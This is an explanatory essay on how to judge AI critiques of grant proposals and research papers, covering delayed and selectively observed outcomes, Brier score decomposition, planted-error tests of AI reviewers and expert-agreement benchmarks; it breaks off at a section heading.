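# Judging AI critique when the outcome is years away

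## What it means for a critique to be right, and why the answer comes late

Language models now assess grant proposals, manuscripts, business ideas and research plans, and funders, founders and authors have begun to act on the results. A critique is an evaluation of such a plan that names flaws, predicts an outcome or advises a change. Readers can check some parts of a critique immediately, but others depend on what happens to the plan over several years, and if nobody carries out the plan, it may never be possible to check them. Judging the critic in the meantime is a measurement problem, and the tools for it come mostly from weather forecasting, economics and machine learning.

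This problem has already arisen in a British grant competition. In June, CRANE (2026), a cyber-security research network funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months and up to £50,000 each. One of its seven criteria was whether the workplan, team and timescale were realistic. CRANE said in the call that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, with human reviewers accountable for their reviews and a panel making the final ranking. In September, an AI tool rejected half of the applications before any human had looked at them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics objected, and CRANE promised to run the review again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

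Suppose one of the rejected applicants proposed a project to detect tampered sensor data in hospital robots, and the tool made three comments: the dataset named in the proposal contains no tampered readings, the project will fail to deliver within nine months, and it would succeed if the team dropped the hospital trial and worked in simulation.

### Three claims in one critique

Anyone with access to the dataset can check the claim about it today. Some claims that a flaw exists are harder to judge, since experts may disagree about whether a method suits a question, but they can debate this without waiting for any future event.

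The claim that the project will fail is a forecast that no one can check before the summer of 2027, and even then one result is weak evidence about the critic. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes this point about scoring decisions by their results in general, since the outcome usually depends on how some uncertainty resolves, which the decision-maker does not control. A tool that gave the project a 30% chance of success has not made a mistake if the project succeeds. Failure would not show that the critic's stated reason was right either, because the project may collapse for a reason unrelated to the dataset, such as its only research assistant taking another job.

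The advice to work in simulation is a claim that the project will go better with it than without it, but only one of those versions will ever exist. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, includes the effects of decisions among the things that the person asking for an opinion can rarely verify, because evidence about the option not taken seldom turns up. Comparing many projects, some with the advice and some without, can show whether it helps on average, but not whether it would have helped this team.

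A critic can easily be right on one of these and wrong on another. The dataset may really lack tampered readings, but the team may notice in the second week, find a better one and finish on time. The switch to simulation may let the team finish the project, but with a result that no hospital can use. Something similar seems to happen with overall ratings. In the early pilot results in The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, human experts placed a paper on forest regeneration at the 50th percentile and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th, although the model's list of criticisms appeared to cover 88% of theirs. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research, suggests that the model may have given the same flaws less weight. It also says the overlap may be partly illusory. GPT-5 Pro did the matching itself, and it reported a 75% match on one very important criticism that its own list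 does not seem to contain.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, recommends assessing an idea's novelty, its feasibility and the usefulness of feedback on it separately, for much the same reason. A single score for a critic would average abilities that need not go together, and a tool that reliably finds errors may still be unable to predict which projects will work.

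### Four obstacles to checking

The most obvious obstacle is delay. Nine-month pilots are about as short as funded research gets, yet CRANE asks grant holders to fill in an impact questionnaire every year for up to five years after they end. Startups take longer. In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) ran a small test of AI venture assessment on companies that went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014, because he needed companies with known outcomes. An AI model tested on today's proposals will probably be out of use before most of their outcomes are known.

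Sometimes waiting does not help, because nobody has settled what would count as success. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a researcher who wants to study AI-driven news systems in a language with few speakers. The field has no established dataset or agreed measure of success, and the researcher might spend the whole first year making the research possible. It is unclear whether a project that ends with a usable dataset but no findings has failed. Startups raise a similar problem. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) presents a system that reads the description of a proposed startup, checks its claims about the market against public evidence and returns a verdict of PASS, WARN or FAIL. To test the verdicts, its developers needed a proxy label, an early or easily measured signal used in place of the outcome that matters, and they chose one based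 on later funding and exits. A profitable company whose owners never raise money or sell it could well be labeled a failure. Of the 26 companies that Manchuliantsau examined, five had outcomes so mixed that he left them out of the success-or-failure analysis.

Proxies for research can be even further removed from what they are meant to measure. One benchmark in the survey, AI Idea Bench, estimates an idea's feasibility from the citation impact of papers related to its steps. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* objects that this gives evidence about those papers, and that it remains an open question whether it also gives evidence about the idea's feasibility.

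Some projects never produce an outcome. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are visible only for the cases that someone chose to fund, publish or carry out. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer, who sees how well a candidate works only after hiring them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. A court that detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back for the hearing, which is what its risk tool is meant to predict.

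Grants follow this pattern. CRANE requires reports only from grant holders, so its records can show that a project the reviewers liked failed, but never that one they turned down would have worked. Having humans check a language model's rejections makes the process more careful but does not close this gap. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the Spanish funder La Caixa has language models score proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two human experts for a quick look. If both experts also judge a proposal weak, La Caixa rejects it without a full review and never sees how the project would have turned out.

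The projects that go ahead are also a skewed sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem gets worse when the human decision-maker saw information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a panel overrules a low AI score because its members know the team and trust it. If the project succeeds, the low score looks wrong, but the success is weak evidence about the other low-scoring proposals, which had no such team.

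*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial remedy that relies on differences between decision-makers. If chance largely determines who handles which case, the lenient ones' approvals show what happens in the sort of case that the strict ones refuse. The cleanest solution is to carry out every proposal. In *rTaste* (2026), six AI models proposed small experiments in language processing, forecast whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the proposals. A separate AI system then attempted every experiment, whatever its rank. This works because the experiments are small, but no funder will carry out every proposal when each one costs £50,000.

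The last obstacle is that a critique can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any forecast published with enough authority would alter the economic activity it described and so invalidate itself. A traffic forecast can do this when drivers avoid the road where it predicts a jam. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself come true.

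Either can happen to a grant applicant. If the team in the example reads the comment about the dataset and replaces it, the forecast of failure may turn out false because the criticism was good. If CRANE rejects the proposal, the project fails for lack of money and the forecast comes true. A rejection can also reduce an applicant's later funding. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores fell just above or just below a funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line collected more than twice as much further funding as those just below it. Part of the gap arose because rejected applicants were less likely to apply again, and the study did not find that research done with the first grant explained it. Anyone who later used funding records to check the reviewers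 would conclude that they had judged the applicants very well, even though the two groups' scores were nearly identical.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose, leaving the obstacles aside, that 100 proposals all go ahead, everyone agrees afterwards which ones succeeded, and 10 did. The base rate, the share of cases in a group that succeed, is then 10%. Before any of the work began, two critics gave each proposal a probability of success. Critic A gave every proposal 10%. Critic B gave 40% to 20 proposals, of which 8 succeeded, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 succeeded.

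Both critics have perfect calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the cases that B put at 40%, 40% succeeded, and the same holds for B's 2.5% and A's 10%. The critics differ in discrimination, which is how well their scores separate successes from failures. A funder with money for 20 projects would have to choose at random from A's list and could expect 2 successes, while the top 20 on B's list contain 8.

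Counting correct verdicts would be a poor way to capture this, if only because a critic that always predicts failure is right about 90 of the 100. The usual measure is the Brier score: take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, square it, and average over all cases. Lower is better. For critic A, each of the 10 successes costs 0.9², or 0.81, and each of the 90 failures costs 0.1², or 0.01, which averages to 0.09. For critic B the 20 favoured proposals cost 4.8 in total and the other 80 cost 1.95, and 6.75 divided by 100 is 0.0675. (Some papers add up the squared gaps for success and for failure separately, which doubles every figure.)

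The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If the true chance of success is q and the critic says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The critic can't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Squaring matters because, if the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, a critic who believed that a proposal had a 10% chance would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying so and only 0.10 for saying zero.

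The same rearrangement takes a whole record apart, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through it for forecasts that take only a few values. Collect all the proposals that received the same probability p, and let q now stand for the share of them that succeeded. The average score in that group is again (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over all the proposals, the first part measures miscalibration. The average of the second part equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, minus the average of (q − b)². That last quantity measures discrimination, since it grows as the success rates of the groups spread away from the base rate. The result is

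**Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + b(1 − b)**

Weather forecasters call the first two terms reliability and resolution. The third depends only on the pool of proposals, so it is the same for every critic. B's discrimination is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0225, which accounts for its whole advantage over A.

| Critic | Miscalibration | Discrimination | b(1 − b) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
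| A: 10% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B: 40% for 20, 2.5% for 80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| B with its two probabilities swapped | 0.1406 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.2081 |

Critic A always states the base rate, b. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that this is the only way to be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination at all. It scores exactly b(1 − b), which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats as the score a useful forecast has to beat. That threshold depends on the base rate. The Center for Open Science, which runs a contest in forecasting whether published findings replicate, uses a baseline of 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. This is sensible where about half the findings replicate. But in a pool where one proposal in ten succeeds, a critic could score 0.15, beating that baseline,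 and still do worse than someone who read none of the proposals and stated the base rate each time, which would score 0.09.

A critic can get a high discrimination score and still be wrong, as the bottom row of the table shows. The discrimination term measures how far apart the groups are, regardless of which one the critic preferred. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time. That forecaster gets the highest possible discrimination score, and the error shows up under miscalibration instead.

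Looking at calibration alone is no safer. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method for adjusting image classifiers' probabilities that earlier work had praised for its low calibration error. On one standard set of images, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh. But it also reduced discrimination so much that the Brier score more than doubled and the share of misclassified images rose from about 5% to 11%. A tool for reviewing grants could fail in the same way if its developers tuned it only to make its probabilities match the historical success rate.

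Manchuliantsau separates calibration and the ability to rank cases from what he calls decision utility, which is whether acting on the ranking leads to better results than some other policy would. A low Brier score means the critic's forecasts were accurate, but it does not show that the flaws the critic lists are real or that its advice would help.

### When someone acts on the forecast

Critics A and B were easy to test because all 100 proposals went ahead. Suppose the funder instead trusts B and pays only for the 20 proposals that B gave a 40% chance of success. Eight succeed, and nobody learns how the other 80 would have done. The critics' forecasts are the same as before, but they can now be scored only on the 20 funded proposals. B gave all of these the same probability, so its discrimination is zero, and its Brier score is 0.24, which anyone could get by stating the 40% base rate.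 A scores 0.33 and looks badly miscalibrated, because it gave a 10% chance to a group in which 40% succeeded.

Checking only some forecasts does not in itself remove the incentive to be honest. Lehmann observes that a proper scoring rule keeps its properties when it is multiplied by a constant, so a forecaster who faces a fixed chance of being checked still does best by being honest. Incomplete checking becomes a problem when the forecast determines which cases are checked. If a critic's low probabilities lead straight to rejection, those cases go unchecked, and the critic is never penalized for a low probability that was wrong.

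A funder could test some of its rejections by funding a few of the rejected proposals at random, but it would learn slowly. Eight extra grants at CRANE's maximum would cost £400,000, in a call with a budget of about £580,000. If 2 of the 80 rejected proposals would succeed if funded, there is about an 81% chance that a random eight would include neither.

Reactions to the forecast cause a different distortion. Suppose every team works harder when its forecast is worse, so that a team told p succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. A team told 10% then succeeds 82% of the time, and a team told 90% succeeds only 18% of the time. Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting success rate. *Performative Prediction* recounts how three scholars used this type of argument to answer Morgenstern, arguing that a forecast that matches its own consequences exists in principle if outcomes respond to forecasts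 without sudden jumps. Such a forecast may not be worth having. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions which shape events can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, as happens when a critic tells every team 50%. A critic that told every team 10% would get a poor Brier score of about 0.67, but 82% of the teams would succeed.

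## Tests with planted errors

Planted-error tests rely on claims that a reader can check at once, like the comment about the dataset in the hospital-robot proposal. A tester takes a proposal whose dataset contains tampered readings and edits the description so that the dataset no longer contains them. The tester, who therefore knows the right answer from the start, asks an AI critic to review the edited proposal without mentioning the change. A review that points out the problem counts as a hit. The tester also asks for a review of the original, and the same complaint there counts as a false alarm.

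Two rates summarize the result. Sensitivity is the share of flawed copies in which the critic reports the planted flaw, and specificity is the share of clean copies in which it reports no flaw. If a critic reports the planted flaw in 60 of 100 flawed copies and reports a flaw in 20 of 100 clean ones, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 80%. Both rates are needed because, when the planted flaw is in the dataset, a critic that complains about the dataset in every proposal has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

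How much a funder should trust an alarm also depends on how common the flaw is. Half the copies in the test had the flaw. If only 10 of the next 100 real proposals have it, the same critic will catch 6 of them and raise false alarms on 18 of the other 90, so three-quarters of its alarms will be wrong.

### What AI critics catch

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made three flawed copies of each. Each copy contained up to four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error, such as a mismatch between methods and results. The 357 errors ranged from subtle, like a flipped sign on a minor term, to blatant, like percentages that add up to more than 100. The team tested twelve AI reviewing systems, and a panel of three language models decided whether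 each review had found each error.

The table shows the percentage of errors caught by three plain models and by Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and look up papers. The short request was one sentence asking for a referee report. The detailed instructions for the plain models were 978 lines long.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
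|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |

With the short request, changing only the model changed the detection rate by about 50 percentage points. For some systems, the instructions mattered almost as much. Claude Code had the same tools in both conditions, but with the short request it only read the astrophysics papers and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers, and its detection rate more than doubled.

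In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) got a similar effect from a much smaller change. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference and gave them to two older open-weight models. The models found 12.1% of the errors when the prompt only asked for a review, and 22.2% when Alharbi added a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper's claims. A detection rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the set of errors, so a funder's own setup may produce a quite different rate from a published one.

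The astrophysics test also included Skepthical, a system built by the same team, which downloads cited papers and checks equations and numbers with code. It caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. In astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had learned enough of that literature in training to spot a misattributed claim. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 machine learning conference reviews, caught less than 2% of the errors in either field, presumably because it had learned to imitate the language of reviews but not to check a paper.

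Different systems also miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. Pooling critics can therefore catch more errors, but it also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If two critics each have 80% specificity and their false alarms are independent, only 64% of clean copies will pass both.

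Human reviewers are a weak baseline on such tests. In a study that William Baxt and colleagues published in 1998, 203 reviewers for a medical journal found about a third of the ten major errors in a fictitious manuscript, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes another experiment, in which investigators put nine significant errors into manuscripts on randomized trials. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found at most one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified the inserted flaw.

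Some recent AI systems do far better than that. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) cites a preprint by Brian and colleagues, who deliberately inserted errors into clinical trials and checked whether people or AI found more. In *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, which seems to be a news report on the same study, Гоменюк (2026) wrote that language models outperformed people and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%. Low detection rates from older or weaker models are therefore poor evidence about what the best current ones can do.

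### Harsh and generous verdicts

An editor or funder with many submissions may read a critic's verdict before its list of flaws, and a planted-error test can examine both. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four models 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of their 800 reviews (75.6%). Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each manuscript. The weakest model detected 17.0% of these flaws and the strongest 60.5%.

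Hamroun describes the harsh verdicts as low specificity. This use of the term is looser than the one above, because "major revision" does not assert that any particular flaw exists, and a demanding reviewer could find real weaknesses in an article that the editors of *Nature* had accepted. The disagreement between the models is harder to explain away. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another recommended it for all of the same articles. The second model's verdicts would therefore not help an editor decide which papers needed serious work.

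The models that Alharbi tested were too lenient, although training may make models harsh. Human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 out of 10 to the clear rejections in the sample and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. Working from the text alone, the two models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. When the models also received the figures, one model's scores rose as high as 8.1, while error detection fell. About half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received.

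*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) used a counterfactual design, which compares reviews of versions of the same paper that differ only in the tester's edits. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test of this kind on 133 accepted papers in AI and language processing. Some edits damaged the paper's soundness, and others, the controls, changed only its surface. Compared with the controls, the damaging edits had no statistically significant effect on the reviews' scores, sentiment or choice of topics. Without the controls, a lower score after a damaging edit could be due to chance, since reviews vary from one run to the next, or to a reaction to any change in wording.

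### Damaged grant proposals

Most of these tests use finished papers. Grant proposals describe planned work, and their flaws are often about feasibility. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) uses six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds CRANE. The researchers devised 42 alterations, each meant to weaken one of six qualities: funding, timeline, competence of the team, alignment with the call, clarity or impact. For example, one alteration squeezed tasks into an unrealistic schedule, and another removed key personnel.

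The proposals were confidential, so the team used GPT-OSS-20B, a model small enough to run offline on a single graphics processor. It reviewed each proposal in three ways: all at once, in groups of related sections, and as a "council" of five personas, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. Overall, the reviews detected 21.2% of the alterations. Reviewing groups of sections worked best, with an average detection score of 0.29 (a full hit counted as 1 and a partial hit as 0.5). The other two methods each averaged 0.17, although the council used far more computation.

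CRANE covered whether an applicant's workplan, team and timeline were realistic, and the model was not good at spotting errors planted in these. Across the three methods, it clearly identified changes to the team about 8% of the time and changes to the timeline about 21%. Larger models may do better, but a funder would need to test that on proposals before relying on results from papers.

The section-based method also gave scores about 1.2 points lower than the other two on a six-point scale. Thorne and colleagues take its higher detection rate as a sign that it was more accurate and not merely harsher. The detection rate alone can't show this, because a reviewer that makes more criticisms will find more planted flaws by chance. Their reliability figures give the claim some support. About half of the variation in the section-based scores reflected differences between versions of the proposals,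 compared with 14% for the single reading and 11% for the council. The rest was noise between repeated reviews.

### Clean copies with real errors

In these tests, a "clean" document is usually just one the tester has not altered, so it may already contain errors. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes an AI search for counterexamples in 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026. The search found an easily fixed error in about 30% of them, and one that required reworking a central claim in 6%. For 137 preprints from August and September, the shares were 16% and 1.5%. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues have told him that they now run drafts through an AI model before posting, which may be one reason for the drop.

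An untouched paper can still contain real errors, so a tester who counts every complaint about it as a false alarm penalizes critics for finding them, and may penalize the best critics most. Testers can avoid this by counting only complaints about the point they altered in the other copy. Zubeldia and colleagues took a more laborious approach, using language models and software checks to sort the complaints about their untouched copies into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases.

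Their "false-positive rate" is the share of a system's complaints that this process classed as false. In the earlier example, it corresponds to the 18 wrong alarms out of 24, whereas specificity is based on the 18 out of 90. In astrophysics, the rate was below 9% for every system except two small open-weight ones. In machine learning, six of the nine other systems stayed below 10%, but the three plain models with detailed instructions had rates of 11.5% to 22.7%. The original papers seem to have had many flaws, since Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly false.

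The share of a critic's complaints that are false can rise even when the critic improves. In machine learning, the detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total complaints fell from 131 to 69. Most of the complaints removed were general comments, which were rarely wrong.

Complaints about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Among the frontier systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints, and they accounted for half of all false positives. But these percentages depend on how well the checking worked. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical complaints, and the human check covered only one paper and only the detection of planted errors. Still, an author who receives an AI objection to an equation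 would be wise to rework the derivation before changing anything.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because of how testers make them. Alharbi made each of the 145 errors detectable by leaving contradicting evidence elsewhere in the manuscript. For example, a changed figure in the abstract still disagreed with the results. This makes a miss easier to interpret, but the critic only has to compare two passages. A researcher who has misunderstood a method will often describe it the same wrong way throughout, so there is no contradiction to find. Missing information is hard to notice for a similar reason. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, and the grant reviewers never noticed when Thorne and colleagues removed the explanations of acronyms.

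Testers can also produce errors that no author would make. Language models often write the edits, and an edit that clashes with the surrounding text may be easy to spot for that reason. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark that uses generated contradictions, human raters checked that the new text read naturally and had no obvious signs of AI writing. In the grant study, the reviewers were best at spotting alignment problems, which the team had created by altering the funding call rather than the proposal. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model had been trained on many such calls and detected the departure from the usual pattern. They advise treating their detection rates as upper bounds.

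Some planted errors are harder to score because a sensible reviewer might not mention them. The subtle errors in the astrophysics test included typos and a number whose second decimal place differed between the abstract and the body. A critic that noticed one of these errors but left it out to concentrate on the main argument would count as having missed it. Li objects more broadly that spotting inserted errors has little in common with the usual review of a life-science paper.

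Papers that their authors later corrected or retracted offer a partial answer, because their errors were not planted. A benchmark called SPOT contains 91 such errors from 83 published papers, each confirmed by the paper's authors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that none of the models SPOT's developers tested in 2025 found more than 21.1% of the errors, and that at most 6.1% of any model's complaints matched a known error. Newer models would probably do better. Some of the unmatched complaints may also have been right, because the answer key lists only errors that someone had already found and confirmed. Retractions are a skewed sample for the same reason, and a newer model's training data may include the retraction notices.

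Some flaws leave no trace in the document. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study in which Luo and colleagues examined hidden failures, some natural and some induced, in the work of automated research systems. The test set was balanced between sound and flawed cases, so guessing would be right about half the time. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right in 53.7% of cases, while those who also had records of how the work was done were right in 81.5%. Grant reviewers never have such records, because nobody has done the work yet.

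### From a flaw to a failed project

A critic that catches planted errors and rarely raises false alarms has shown that it can read a document carefully, which is useful to an author fixing a draft. Its success on these tests is much weaker evidence of whether it can tell that a project will fail. In Gehrunger's figures for the older preprints, roughly 200 papers had errors with a simple repair and 39 had errors that affected a central claim. A critic that found all of these errors and predicted each time that the main result would need reworking would have been wrong about five times in six.

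Planted-error tests rarely distinguish errors that would do serious damage from errors that are easy to fix. The severity levels in the astrophysics test describe how glaring an error is within its type, but a glaring error, such as percentages that add up to 110, may take only a minute to correct. A missing control group may be easy to overlook in the text and impossible to repair once the experiment is over. A test could grade its planted flaws by how much damage they would do, but someone would have to estimate the damage without seeing the outcome. No one carried out the altered grant proposals, for example, so no team ever tried to work to the compressed timetable.

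## Expert panels as the standard

A panel of experts usually estimates how much damage a flaw would do to a project that nobody has carried out. A tester can ask the panel for its own verdicts and count how often an AI critic reaches the same ones, or ask the panel to grade the critic's comments. Either way, the experts' opinions are the standard, so it matters how often experts agree with each other, because no critic can match two experts who give opposite verdicts on the same paper.

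### How far experts agree

The organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have tested this twice. In 2014 they randomly split the reviewers into two committees and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). In 2021 they did the same with 10% of submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

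The committees' disagreement may seem modest because both rejected most papers, so much of their agreement was about rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

The 2021 figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of papers. If both had chosen that many at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices. The committees did better than chance, but their results were much closer to chance than to full agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when people always agree, is about 0.34 here.

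Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary, which is discouraging for grant competitions that fund only a small share of applicants. Grant reviewers can also disagree more than these committees did. In a 2018 experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written comments. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, and the reviewers would presumably have agreed more if some of the applications had been poor.

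### What a match can prove

Suppose two experts each make the right call on 80% of proposals, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of proposals and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A critic that was always right would match each expert on only 80% of proposals. A critic that copied the first expert would match that expert every time but still be right on only 80% of proposals. To match an expert more than 80% of the time, a critic has to share some of that expert's mistakes.

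Developers often aim for the lower target of agreeing with a human as well as another human does. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer has reached it for the scores it gives papers, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). In the example, the target would be 68% agreement. A critic could also reach that by copying one expert on 36 proposals out of 100 and tossing a coin for the other 64, but it would make the right call only 61% of the time. The Stanford tool is surely better than that, but its developers calibrated it on reviews from a machine-learning conference, so some of its agreement may come from learning what those reviewers tend to like.

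### Safety researchers compare proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tried to make expert opinion on AI safety research more consistent before testing AI models against it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic and had it infer which questions might have led to them. They added some questions of their own and narrowed the list to 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.

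Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. Four researchers read each set of three. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements before revising its scores. Because nobody discussed a proposal with the other pair, Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who had not influenced that researcher.

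The table shows how often those preferences agreed, as a percentage, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Chance would give about 50%.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 (123) | 46 (114) |
| Medium | 49 (171) | 42 (174) |
| Strong | 59 (76) | 68 (65) |
| All | 53 (370) | 49 (353) |

According to the paper's summary, discussion and filtering for confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. This increase compares all the early preferences with only the most confident fifth of the later ones. Across all confidence levels, agreement did not rise after the discussions. Among the confident preferences, it rose by nine points, but there were so few comparisons that this could easily be chance. The table supports asking experts how confident they are more strongly than it supports having them talk to each other.

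To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues took pairs of proposals in which the same researcher had scored both with strong confidence after discussion, even if the proposals answered different questions. They kept only pairs with scores at least two points apart, and limited each proposal to ten pairs because one had appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The right answer for each pair is the proposal that its researcher preferred. Scores for the same proposals, drawn from researchers in the other discussion pairs, favoured that proposal 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy.

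Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 AI models tested, choosing the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. It was the only one to beat chance by a margin that was unlikely to be luck, and only narrowly, since a score based on 92 pairs could be off by about ten points in either direction. Extra reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, so newer models may well do better.

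Some of the errors had little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The comparison with humans was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not.

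### What filtering for agreement removes

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Removing these disagreements improves an answer key. Another 23% arose because the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% because they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A funder most needs help with these last two kinds, but filtering for confidence and a clear gap in scores tends to remove them as well.

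Among confident preferences between proposals for the same question, requiring a gap of two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. The remaining pairs are easier to judge, so a critic could do well on them and still be no help with a shortlist of similar proposals.

Filtering also doesn't remove mistakes that experts make confidently. Suppose a proposal rests on an unfashionable idea that would work. If only some of the researchers see its merit, they may score it close to its rivals or report less confidence, and the filter removes the pairs that include it. But if a researcher confidently dismisses the proposal, it stays in the benchmark as the worse one, and a critic that recognizes its merit loses points.

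A critic can also match a panel by learning its members' preferences. In one version of the test, the models saw examples of the researchers' earlier preferences. This improved some models' scores, but their written explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the main benchmark for this reason.

### Scientists grade individual criticisms

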